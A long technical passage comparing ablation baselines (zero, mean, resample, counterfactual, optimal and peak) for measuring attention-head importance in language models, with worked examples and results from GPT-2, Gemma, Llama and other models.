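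Contradictions with other components are easiest to see when two heads carry the same signal. Suppose each head outputs +1 when the answer is "John" and −1 when it is "Mary", both equally often, and the logit difference in favour of "John" is five times the sum. On a "John" prompt the sum is 2, and the model gives "John" a probability above 0.9999. Setting one head to 0 reduces the sum to 1, which still gives "John" a probability above 0.99, and the KL divergence from the original output is about 0.006. Setting the head to −1 instead reduces the sum to 0, which makes the two names equally likely and raises the KL divergence to about 0.69. Resampling flips the head's sign in this way on half of the prompts, so its average effect is about 0.35, more than 50 times the effect of removing the signal.

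Whether that head "matters" depends on the claim under test. A false signal from the head changes the model's output, so resampling correctly rejects the hypothesis that the head's value makes no difference. But the model works almost as well without the head, and an effect of 0.35 would be a poor measure of the information it supplies.

### The argument for the least harmful constant

To isolate deletion, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They break this question into four requirements:

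1. The score measures how close the ablated model's predictions are to the full model's, averaged over the task's texts.
2. The experimenter changes only the component's value and leaves the rest of the model alone.
3. The replacement carries no information about the particular text, which makes the ablation total.
4. Among all replacements that satisfy these conditions, the relevant one is the one that harms the model least.

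The argument depends mostly on the fourth requirement. Suppose that two baselines both remove everything a head conveys about the text, but one has an effect of 0.3 and the other 0.1. The missing information cannot explain the extra 0.2, because both baselines remove the same information. The additional damage must come from the value the first baseline inserts.

Optimal ablation follows from these requirements. Write $g(a)$ for the average loss when a constant $a$ replaces the head's output on every text:

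$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[L(M_{h \leftarrow a}(X),\, M(X))\big] \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a g(a)$$

Here $L$ is a loss such as KL divergence, and $D$ is the distribution of task texts. The full model's loss against itself is zero, so $g(a)$ equals the ablation effect, and the optimal effect is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$.

The proof that no other total ablation has a smaller effect is short. Let $B$ be any replacement that is independent of the text, whether fixed or random. Because of this independence, knowing that $B$ took the value $b$ reveals nothing about the text, so the average loss in that case is $g(b)$. Averaging over the possible values of $B$ gives

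$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_B[g(B)] \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

An average cannot be smaller than the minimum. The result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, provided they all use the same texts and loss. It does not cover counterfactual ablation or added noise, which are partial ablations.

With a linear readout and squared error, the optimal constant is again the mean. For vectors, suppose later layers multiply the head output by a matrix $W(X)$ that is independent of that output. The error to minimise is $\mathbb{E}\,\|W(X)(a - h(X))\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[W(X)^\top W(X)]\,(a - m)$, where $m$ is the mean of $h(X)$, so the gradient is zero at $a = m$. With a nonlinear readout, the mean can be a bad choice. For the earlier head whose output later layers square, mean ablation gives an error of 1, while replacing the output with either 1 or −1 gives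 no error.

There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real model, so Li and Janson search for it. They start from the head's mean on the task and improve it with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the constant to lower the loss on a small batch of texts. For single components on IOI, they fit a separate vector for each token position, pooling the later positions as they do for the mean. They substitute the constant before the output projection, so it can only add to the residual stream what the head itself could write.

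### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson applied six baselines to each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured the effects in KL divergence.

| Baseline | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
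| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation has about a ninth of the effect of zero ablation and a third of the effect of mean ablation. If the argument for the least harmful constant is right, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the effect measured with zero ablation, 67% with mean ablation and 82% with resampling. Optimal and mean ablation would have equal effects in the simple linear case, so the difference between them also shows how far the later layers are from that case.

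These percentages compare each baseline with the optimal one, so they do not measure how much zero, mean and resample ablation disagree with each other about particular heads. If every head's effect under optimal ablation were exactly a third of its effect under mean ablation, the two methods would rank the heads identically, and a researcher who only wanted a ranking could use either.

The rank correlations do concern the order of components, but they take counterfactual ablation as the standard. Li and Janson justify this by noting that the matched prompts share most of their tokens, so the inserted value rarely contradicts the rest of the model. They consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best earlier estimate of deletion on tasks that allow matched prompts. Without that premise, the correlation of 0.907 shows that two methods agree, but not that either is correct. The low correlation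 for zero ablation still shows that zeros and matched prompts order the same 156 components substantially differently.

The comparison with counterfactual ablation also varies between components. The median ratio of 88.9% suggests that the two methods nearly agree for a typical component, but the average counterfactual effect is more than eight times the average optimal effect. Most of that gap must come from a minority of components with large counterfactual effects, which are the ones a researcher would most want to measure correctly.

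### Evidence from whole circuits

The differences grow when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. Li and Janson treat GPT-2 small as a network of 32,491 connections between components and search for small sets of connections that reproduce its predictions. For 1,000-connection circuits on IOI, loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

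The comparison with counterfactual ablation matters most because the proof does not guarantee its result. Substituting activations from a matched prompt removes less information than substituting a constant, so if both baselines only deleted information, counterfactual ablation should have the smaller effect. In a talk on the paper, Li and Janson present the opposite result as evidence that spoofing causes most of the loss. The inference is plausible, but some of the constants' advantage could come from fitting them to the circuit, which counterfactual ablation does not do.

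Comparing two tasks also suggests this mechanism, without relying on that inference. The second task, Greater-Than, asks the model to complete sentences such as "The conflict began in 1789 and ended in 17" with a later year. All its prompts follow one template, so a resampled output comes from a sentence with the same structure. On IOI, the original and resampled sentences often differ in structure, so their tokens do not line up. The circuits that Li and Janson found for Greater-Than had a loss of 0.056 under resampling and 0.029 under optimal ablation, a ratio of about two. For IOI the losses were 1.779 and 0.176, a ratio of about ten. The tasks differ in other ways too, but mismatched tokens would produce this pattern.

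Li and Janson also tested the circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for the two tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuits of the same size had losses 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than, so the manual circuits come fairly close to the best available. Under the other baselines, even smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% lower than the manual ones on IOI and 70 to 84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson conclude that the other baselines exaggerate the loss of circuits that contain the important components. This conclusion depends on the manual circuits being largely right. A critic could instead argue that optimal ablation produces losses too low to reveal what the manual circuits lack.

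In the same paper, Li and Janson tested noise as a baseline in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the tokens that name the subject reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a fitted constant reduced it to 8.7%. The larger drop with the constant fits the view that noise leaves some information about the subject in place.

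They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. At the last token, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant, while no group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak with the constant is high partly because the constant was fitted to maximise recovery. The fitting cannot explain why the constant gave lower figures than noise in the middle layers, where noise seems to spread small effects over layers that contribute little.

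### A constant can carry information about the task

The constant used in optimal ablation reveals nothing about the particular text, but it can still carry a great deal of information about the task. Head C from the earlier example outputs 2 on every task prompt and 0 on all other text. The optimal constant on task prompts is 2, so the optimal effect is 0, even if the model could not do the task without that signal. On IOI, a fitted constant can likewise signal to later layers that a name should come next. Mean ablation over task prompts also fails to detect this kind of contribution.

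Li and Janson define importance relative to a chosen task. Under that definition, this result is intended, because head C does not help the model distinguish one task prompt from another. A researcher who wants to know how the model recognises the task needs a broader set of texts. The researcher can use optimal ablation on that set, since a single constant for all token positions requires no matched prompts, but the measured effect then applies to the broader set.

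The constant used in optimal ablation also depends on the loss. Suppose a head outputs 0 on 90% of texts and 10 on the rest, with a linear readout. For squared error, the best constant is the mean, 1, which gives an average error of 9, compared with 10 for a constant of 0. For absolute error, the best constant is 0, which gives an average error of 1, compared with 1.8 for a constant of 1. Neither constant is the head's true neutral value. Two research groups that both report optimal ablation can therefore insert different vectors into the same head if they use different losses.

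In an appendix on limitations, Li and Janson concede that they have no precise definition of a component's importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is correct. They prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest effect among total ablations. The claim that the smallest effect is the right measure depends on the fourth requirement, which a researcher asking a different question need not accept.

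### What the search can miss

Gradient descent does not always find the best constant. Any constant it finds gives an effect at least as large as the true minimum on the same texts, so a better search could only lower the 11.1%, 33.0% and 17.7% in the GPT-2 results. A single harmless constant is enough to show that the model can do without the head's information on those texts. A large effect is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the information matters or that the search stopped too early.

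The error can go the other way if a researcher fits the constant and measures its effect on the same small sample, because the constant may fit quirks of that sample. Measuring the effect on new texts checks for this. In the factual-recall experiment, Li and Janson fitted their constants on 60% of the data and measured the effects on the remaining 40%.

Some spoofing may be unavoidable. Li and Janson note that a component which normally carries strong, exact information may have no value that conveys uncertainty about which text the model received. In the two-input classifier, suppose later layers round whatever they receive to the nearer of the component's two usual values. Every constant would then commit the model to one label instead of producing (0.5, 0.5), and even the optimal effect would be infinite. An optimal effect is therefore an upper limit on the harm from deletion only if the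 least harmful constant does not also activate another mechanism that compensates for the deletion.

Training a model with dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero, could give every component a neutral value. Later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information, and Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately. But the retrained model would differ from the one under study. Dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many parts, which makes it harder to trace a behaviour to particular heads.

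When the optimal effect is large, a test proposed by Li and Janson can help show what the head contributes. It fits a small number of constants instead of one and uses whichever works best on each text. If two constants are enough to restore the predictions, the head's output acts like a choice between two categories, though the test does not identify those categories. The two-input classifier would pass this test because two constants reproduce it exactly.

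### Can fitted constants create a behaviour?

Fitting adjusts only a few numbers for a single head. For a whole circuit in GPT-2 small, it may fit a constant for every head, every MLP block and the input, about 19,000 numbers in total. Adjusting that many could resemble further training and make an arbitrary set of components appear to perform the task.

Li and Janson reply that constants only remove computation, because a constant adds no new way to transform information about the text. They use one constant per component rather than one per connection, partly to avoid adding capacity. They also checked this concern by comparing circuits found by search with random circuits of similar size. On IOI, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.176 for the circuit found by search. On Greater-Than, the figures were 0.900 and 0.029.

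This is good evidence that fitted constants cannot make just any circuit perform the task. Fitting could still add some behaviour, because the fitted constants removed 40% of the random IOI circuits' loss of 4.529 under mean ablation. Less spoofing could also explain that reduction. To save computing time, the researchers trained the constants for only 200 batches in this comparison, instead of the 10,000 in a full run. A smaller check suggested that longer training would not help the random circuits much.

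More subtly, a constant could activate a mechanism that the model has but does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. IOI gives some reason to doubt that judgment, since a constant that lets the backup heads replace the name movers would have a small effect even though the intact model relies on the name movers.

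### The most common value as a baseline

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* proposes peak ablation, which, like optimal ablation, is an attempt to find a neutral constant. It uses the value that occurs most often. The method treats each entry of a head's output vector as a separate neuron, records the neuron's values over a dataset, sorts them into narrow bins and takes the midpoint of the fullest bin. It requires no gradient descent, and the result does not depend on a loss.

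The paper proposes that a neuron may have a default value when the text contains nothing it responds to, and move away from that value when it detects a relevant feature. It divides the damage from ablation into lost information and the noise that an unusual value adds, much as Li and Janson do. A constant close to the default should add the least noise. For most of the neurons examined, the default is near zero and the values are spread evenly around it, so zero, mean and peak ablation insert nearly the same number. A minority have their peak away from zero, or have two peaks with the mean between them, where few values fall.

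The experiments ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none remained, using three language models and one image model. Without ablation, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.05% of the time. With half of its attention neurons ablated, accuracy was 51.30% for peak ablation, 49.71% for mean and 48.03% for zero. The ranking was the same for OPT 1.3B, another language model, whose loss rose from 2.24 without ablation to 2.93 for peak, 3.09 for mean and 3.19 for zero. The image model's performance did not differ significantly between the three constants.

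RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, behaved differently when only a tenth of its attention neurons remained. Accuracy was 6.37% with peak ablation, which sets each ablated neuron to its most common value, compared with 10.46% with mean ablation and 11.20% with zero ablation. A form of resampling gave the best loss. The model had lost almost all its ability by that point, so this reversal is weak evidence about the effect of ablating one head, but it does show that the most common value is not always the least harmful.

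Resampling usually did far worse than any constant. With half of Mistral's attention neurons resampled, its accuracy was between 17.93% and 27.01%. But the replacements came from random or machine-written text, so the result does not show how resampling from ordinary, matched text would perform. The experiments also ablated neurons scattered across the network. When peak ablation replaces all the entries of one head, it chooses each value separately, so the resulting vector may be one the head never outputs.

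A peak value is a constant that does not depend on the text, so the proof for optimal ablation applies to it. On the same texts and with the same loss, the true optimal constant cannot do more harm than the peak value. Peak ablation takes less compute, and because it fits nothing to the model's predictions, it avoids the concern that the constants encode the task. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* does not compare peak ablation with a fitted constant, so the experiments do not show how much of the remaining spoofing peak ablation would remove from the effect of a whole head.

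## Heads whose importance changes with the baseline

An informal online post from May 2026 describes a search for the attention head that produces a particular signal in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Head 3 of layer 12 appeared to produce it under zero ablation, but no head appeared to under mean ablation.

### A reversal in Gemma-2-2B

The author first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each residual stream vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 16,384 features, of which the autoencoder used 100 at a time. The author then looked for features linked to induction, in which a model that has read "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. To find them, the author compared each feature's average activation on 2,000 artificial sequences containing this pattern with its average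 on matched control sequences. The feature with the largest increase over the controls responds, in ordinary web text, to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

Next, the author ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and recorded how this feature changed. The means came from the same 2,000 sequences.

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
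| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0 | +14% |

The zero-ablation results suggest a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature. Under mean ablation, however, removing head 3 slightly increases the feature, and the largest change comes from removing head 2, which seemed irrelevant under zero ablation.

Head 6 had the largest effect of any head in the layer on the model's copying accuracy. Ablating it reduced a different feature, one that responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30% under both baselines. The baselines therefore gave matching results for one feature and conflicting results for another, so whether they agree depends on what the experimenter measures as well as on the head.

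This evidence is thin because it covers one model, one layer, one size of autoencoder and artificial text, the effect sizes come from a single run, and nobody has reviewed the post. The author also did not try resampling. In Li and Janson's work, the average effects of zero, mean and resample ablation differ by less than a factor of 1.5. The author compares the post's result to a three- to tenfold disagreement among these common methods, but that gap is between them and the fitted constant.

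### Two explanations of the reversal

The paper's explanation is off-distribution damage, because no head outputs exactly zero during training. A simpler possible explanation is that the head's average output increases the feature's activation.

Let $u$ be the direction in the residual stream that activates the feature, and split the head output into its average $m$ and its deviation $d(x)$ as before. Ignoring any rescaling, the feature's activation is

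$$f(x) = c(x) + u \cdot W_O m + u \cdot W_O d(x)$$

where $c(x)$ collects everything the other components contribute. Zero ablation removes both of the head's terms. Since $d(x)$ averages zero, the average activation changes by $-u \cdot W_O m$. Mean ablation removes only the last term, so the average activation does not change at all. If the feature's average activation is 10 and the head's average output supplies 5.7 of it, zero ablation gives −57% and mean ablation gives 0%, which is close to what the author saw. Nothing in this calculation requires the model to malfunction.

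The layout of the experiment favours this explanation. The autoencoder takes its input from the residual stream at the end of layer 12, the same layer as the ablated heads, so only rescaling and one MLP block lie between a head and the feature. An unusual value could still disrupt the MLP block, but it passes through no later layers before reaching the feature.

The mean-ablation percentages appear to be changes in the feature's average activation, so increases on some sequences can cancel decreases on others, as can happen with an average logit difference. A change near zero is therefore weak evidence that a head does not matter.

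Features are not fully linear, because the autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless it is among the 100 strongest. Suppose a head moves a feature to 2 on half of the sequences and to −2 on the rest, and the autoencoder sets the negative values to 0. The average activation is then 1, but mean ablation puts the feature at 0 on every sequence, so the average falls to 0. A feature that switches on and off can therefore respond to mean ablation while one that is almost always on does not. This may be why head 6 affected the phrasing feature under both baselines. The repeated-word feature, which the author chose for its high activation on these sequences, may be on in nearly all of them.

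The mean may also preserve a signal of repetition, as a mean over IOI prompts would, because every test sequence contains a repetition. The post's code inserts one average vector per head at every position. If that vector averages over whole sequences, it mixes outputs at the repeated token with outputs at tokens that repeat nothing, which would weaken the signal. But the feature rose slightly, which suggests that head 3 raises it at most positions, not just at the repetition.

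One measurement would largely separate the two explanations without any ablation. The experimenter multiplies the head's average output by $W_O$, takes the dot product with $u$ and compares the result with the 57% drop. If they match, the direct push accounts for the reversal. To include effects that pass through the MLP block, the experimenter could replace the head output with $\alpha m$ and gradually lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0. The feature should fall roughly in a straight line if the push is steady, but change suddenly or erratically if there is a malfunction near zero. A more direct test is to zero the head and then add back only the component of its average output along $u$. The feature should recover if the push caused the drop, and stay low if other damage did.

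Even if the push explains everything, "head 3 drives the feature" would be only partly true, because the head would raise the feature's general level without determining when it is active.

### When mean ablation does not separate two groups

Park and colleagues faced the opposite difficulty. In the pilot described earlier, mean ablation of reasoning heads and of original-model heads caused about the same loss on AMC, a set of competition problems. The main experiments used zero ablation, which gave these scores for the same model, a small one that had learned from the worked answers of a larger one:

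| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Original-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |

(AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

Park and colleagues defend the choice by saying they want to know what happens to the score when a group of heads is completely switched off. They accept that mean or counterfactual ablation is often preferable for reconstructing a circuit on tightly controlled prompts, but they had no reference distribution they trusted for their own, more varied problems. They also cite earlier studies that removed heads outright to measure their importance, including *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, although that paper's main experiments use mean ablation.

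The first of these reasons is sound, because measuring the effect of complete removal requires removing the heads completely. Mean ablation's failure to separate the groups is a weaker reason. The groups may really be equally important, and a baseline that happened to do extra damage to one group would also separate them. To show that mean ablation was insensitive, the researchers would need a positive control in which they tested it on two groups of heads already known to differ in how much information they supply. If it failed to distinguish those, its failure on the reasoning heads would be little evidence that they are equally important.

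Both results could also be right. Equal losses under mean ablation would indicate that the groups' deviations from their average outputs matter about equally, while unequal losses under zero ablation would indicate that the average outputs themselves differ in importance. An ordinary difference in average outputs would then explain why the original-model heads looked more important on AMC.

That gap may be too small to need an explanation. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 problems, on which the 6.0-point gap between the groups is five answers. The intact model's own score differed by about as much between the main experiment (66.2) and the pilot (about 60). Zeroing the original-model heads did more harm than zeroing the reasoning heads on AMC and GPQA, but less on both AIME sets.

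In the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing either group of heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Zero ablation therefore did not separate the groups on that test, and it raised the score when removing heads that supposedly support reasoning should have lowered it. These results give little reason to think that zero ablation was the better method for telling the groups apart.

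### Heads that attend mostly to the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head has to attend to something. Many heads then attend to the first token, which in most models is a fixed marker that opens every text. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) cites a finding that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B goes to that marker, and notes that researchers commonly interpret such attention as resting, or approximately doing nothing.

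Whether the head really does nothing depends on the first token's value vector $v_0$. Let $a_0$ be the attention weight on that token, and let $w$ be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. Then the head output is

$$r = a_0 v_0 + (1 - a_0)\,w$$

If $v_0$ is close to zero, only the second term remains. The factor $1 - a_0$ then sets how much of $w$ the head outputs. With 95% of the attention on the first token, the head outputs 5% of $w$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) analyses heads in this way and bases the approximation $v_0 \approx 0$ on earlier studies.

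*One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes a similar argument for diffusion language models, which write a text by refining many positions at once instead of adding one token at a time. A weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the weighted average of their lengths:

$$\|r\| \leq \sum_j A_j \|v_j\|$$

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink token whose vector has length 0.1, and the rest on tokens whose vectors have length 10. Its output has a length of at most 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09. Without the sink, the other tokens would get all the attention, and the limit would be 10.

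Alternatively, $v_0$ may have a substantial length, in which case the head would add nearly the same vector to the residual stream whenever it rests. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) provides part of the evidence for a constant vector. It finds that after only two transformer layers, the residual stream at the first position points in almost the same direction whatever the input, even when the researchers remove the opening marker so that the first token is an ordinary word.

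The paper's derivation helps explain why the direction then stays fixed. When a layer divides a vector $x$ by its scale $r(x)$, a small update $\delta x$ changes the result by approximately

$$\frac{\delta x_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where $\delta x_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to $x$. The residual stream at the first position is unusually large, so dividing by its scale leaves very little change. Heads in later layers receive almost the same rescaled vector from that position in every text and compute almost the same $v_0$ from it.

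A fixed direction does not determine the length of $v_0$, because each head multiplies the same vector by its own value matrix, which may or may not shrink it almost to zero. Researchers usually assume that the output is near zero. This is reasonable for a typical resting head, but an experimenter relying on it for a particular head should measure that head's output. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) measures inactivity by the average length of a head's output. Unlike attention weights, this measure can distinguish near-zero outputs from larger ones.

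For the simple linear readout, with a head that outputs one number, the possibilities lead to different results:

| Behaviour of the head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Always rests, with output 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rests, with output 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Rests at 0, but outputs 10 on 2% of tokens | 2.00 | 1.96 |

The head that always outputs 3 is an extreme version of head A, and the two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. The head that is occasionally active gets almost the same score with both baselines, and its output is zero nearly all the time. The objection that zeroed heads never occur in training is therefore much weaker for heads whose output is usually near zero.

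The length of a head's output can still be misleading on its own. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* points out that the contributions of two heads can cancel when the layer adds them up. If one head always adds a large vector and another always subtracts the same vector, the pair has no net effect. Zeroing either head leaves the other's contribution uncancelled, while mean-ablating either head changes nothing.

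### A first-token head that the model needs

A head that attends mostly to the first token can still be important. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair and colleagues found that head 31 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-sequence token. Setting the head to zero lowered the average score on two programming tests by 47.0 points, on general tests by 13.2 and on mathematics by 5.8. They suggest that the head may help create the attention sink for the rest of the model.

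Zeroing head 29 in the second layer lowered scores even more, by 81.3 points on mathematics and 63.4 on programming. The model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, or answered every problem in a programming test with the same function for checking prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such components universal heads and found them in all three Llama models they tested and two of the three Qwen models, typically in the first or second layer.

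*What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that the first position acquires its fixed direction in those same layers. Zero ablation may have prevented the sink from forming, leaving hundreds of later heads without the position they attend to when inactive. This is an inference from two separate studies, but mean ablation could test it. When every text opens with the same marker, a head's output at the first position is always the same, so ablating with a separate mean for each position leaves that output intact, whereas zero ablation removes it. If a universal head's effect comes mainly from building the sink, most of the damage should disappear under this kind of mean ablation, and also when the head is zeroed everywhere except at the first position.

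A single mean for all positions would work less well for this test, because it would replace the output at the first position with a value typical of later tokens and could disturb the sink, as zero ablation does.

### Cases in which the baselines agree

Bair and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation for a different set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the heads that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, they zeroed random groups of heads and estimated each head's share of the lost accuracy. They then ablated the top five heads under both baselines. The figures are average changes in percentage points, with standard deviations over four random samples of the data.

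| Test | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General tests | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The differences between the columns are smaller than the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points and did not lower the arithmetic score, so the large losses depend on which heads are ablated. Both baselines support the conclusion that the selected heads matter a great deal for mathematics and very little for the general tests.

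The agreement is more impressive because the search used zero ablation. Such a search favours heads that look important under its own baseline, perhaps partly by chance, so a second baseline could have given much smaller losses. A search based on mean ablation still might not choose the same five heads, since the comparison leaves out all the heads that the zero-ablation search rejected.

Much of the loss came from two heads; ablating them alone lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues report that an earlier study of arithmetic in this model had identified both. One tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Those numbers change from problem to problem, so a head's average output over many problems is almost useless for solving any one of them. Heads like these should have large deviations from their average, which both baselines remove.

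Ye and colleagues found even closer agreement in Gemma-2 9B, on a task they call off-by-one addition. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model should continue the pattern by answering 7 to "3+3=". With 16 examples in the prompt, it did so 86% of the time. They traced the extra step to six heads and replaced their outputs with the same heads' outputs on a matched prompt containing ordinary sums. The model then gave the ordinary answer every time, scoring 0% on off-by-one addition and 100% on standard addition. Zero ablation and mean ablation produced the same scores. Six randomly chosen heads had little influence.

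The reference distribution explains much of this. Ye and colleagues computed the mean from 100 prompts with ordinary sums, so none of the three baselines contained the signal to add one. A mean over off-by-one prompts might have given a very different result. When the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt where the model only has to repeat a number, the outputs together made the model favour the next number up. They seem to encode the instruction to add one, which is the same in every off-by-one prompt. Averaging over those prompts would therefore preserve the instruction, as it would head C's constant output of 2.

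The identical percentages also exaggerate how closely the baselines agree. On off-by-one prompts, the logit of the off-by-one answer exceeded the ordinary answer's by an average of only 1.26, while on prompts with ordinary sums, the ordinary answer led by 7.17. An ablation can therefore change the preferred answer on a typical off-by-one prompt by moving the logit gap only about 15% of the way towards its value on ordinary sums. Three baselines could shift the logits by different amounts and still all score 0% and 100%.

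### Induction heads and task heads

The broadest comparison is in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, where Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten worked examples of a task and one new case. They compared induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate.

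They ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring induction heads or function vector heads, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Because heads that score high as one type also tend to score high as the other, they repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, but ablating function vector heads still reduced it substantially.

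Yin and Steinhardt use mean ablation for their main results, and report that their findings also hold under zero ablation and when a head's output is replaced with that of another random head. These findings concern which group of heads matters more, so effect sizes could still differ between baselines. Comparing these groups with randomly chosen heads helps because any general damage that a baseline causes affects the random heads too.

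As in the off-by-one study, the reference distribution affects the result. To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task. A head scores highly if this raises the probability of the right answer, so a high-scoring head's average for a task must contain the information that identifies the task. For the ablations, they averaged over all their tasks, which blurs that information. If they had used a separate mean for each task, the replacement would have supplied much of what the ablation was meant to remove, and the function vector heads could have looked unimportant.

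The conclusion changed with the choice of score but not with the choice of baseline. Earlier work had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think this difference in scores is the main reason their results disagree with earlier ones.

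### What the agreeing cases share

For a linear readout with squared error, and a mean from the same prompts as the test, the ratio of the two effects is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{zero}}}{\Delta_{\text{mean}}} = 1 + \frac{m^2}{s^2}$$

A head whose average is half as large as its typical deviation gives a ratio of 1.25, which an accuracy test of ordinary size would often miss. Head A, whose average is six times its deviation, gives a ratio of 37. The two Llama heads that attend to the numbers in a calculation probably have low ratios. The measured accuracy losses cannot be converted into a value for $m^2/s^2$, because accuracy is not a squared error, but the formula shows why the baselines are likely to give similar results for heads that carry details of the particular problem.

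The off-by-one heads and the function vector heads need a different explanation, because the signal they carry is constant within a task. For them, the baselines agree because the reference prompts lack that signal. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes the signal, and so does replacing it with a mean over ordinary sums or over many different tasks.

Three features of the experiments also make agreement between baselines easier to find. All of them ablated groups of heads, which averages out differences between individual heads. The heads were chosen because some evidence suggested that they matter. The experiments measured whether the model's final answer was right, which hides any change too small to alter the answer. The Gemma-2-2B experiment instead ablated single heads and measured the average level of one internal feature, so a constant contribution from one head could appear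 in full.

Baselines that agree on heads chosen in these ways can still disagree on other heads in the model. For example, a head might output 0 on every task prompt but 2 on other text. Zero ablation of this head has no effect on the task. Mean ablation over other text replaces the 0 with a 2, which the head never outputs on the task, and has an effect of 4. A search based on zero ablation would skip this head and miss the disagreement. Recording each head's mean and variance on both sets of prompts would reveal it without any ablation.

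## Compensation by later components after a head is removed

A small ablation effect can mean that a head contributed little to a prediction, or that it contributed a great deal but components in later layers compensated for its removal. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It can happen because later components read the residual stream, so removing the head changes their inputs and may change their outputs.

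### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these cases with two definitions from causal inference. To get the direct effect, the experimenter replaces a component's output but holds every other component at its value from the original run. To get the total effect, the experimenter lets the later components recompute, as in an ordinary ablation. Write $D_b$ for the direct effect under baseline $b$ and $\Delta_b$ for the total effect. The difference between them is the later components' response, $C_b$:

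$$\Delta_b = D_b + C_b$$

If $C_b$ has the opposite sign to $D_b$, the later components compensate. If it has the same sign, the ablation has caused further damage downstream.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of "John", and two baselines each remove all of it, so $D_b = -2$ for both. Under one baseline, a later head responds by adding 1.2, and the total drop is 0.8. Under the other, it adds only 0.3, and the total drop is 1.7. Someone who saw only the totals would think the ablated head mattered about twice as much in the second experiment, although both ablations removed the same contribution.

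Someone searching for the least harmful constant would choose the first baseline and count the extra 0.9 as spoofing. That label is defensible, since something in the second replacement must be keeping the later head from responding. But the 0.8 measures how badly the model does without the head, and this is less than half of what the head normally writes.

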